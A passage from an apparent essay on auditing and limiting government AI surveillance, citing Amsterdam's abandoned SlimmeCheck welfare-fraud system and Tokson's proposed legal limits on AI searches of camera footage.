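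There is some evidence that audits can work when those in charge accept the results. Of the six AI systems compared in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, officials formally dismantled only SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam had developed to detect welfare fraud. Tests had shown that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch. The city worked with outside evaluators and published the results of its trial. But SlimmeCheck was a small local project, and giving it up did not threaten anyone's hold on power.

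Tokson proposes limits that rely less on the goodwill of the people in charge. Courts or legislators could let police search camera footage only after someone reports a crime, only for certain serious crimes, and only for people or places obviously connected to the crime. They could also forbid AI systems from reporting crimes on their own. These rules would make it much harder for a government to search for critics, but they would also prevent it from searching for unknown plotters before an attack, the kind of surveillance Bostrom's argument supports.
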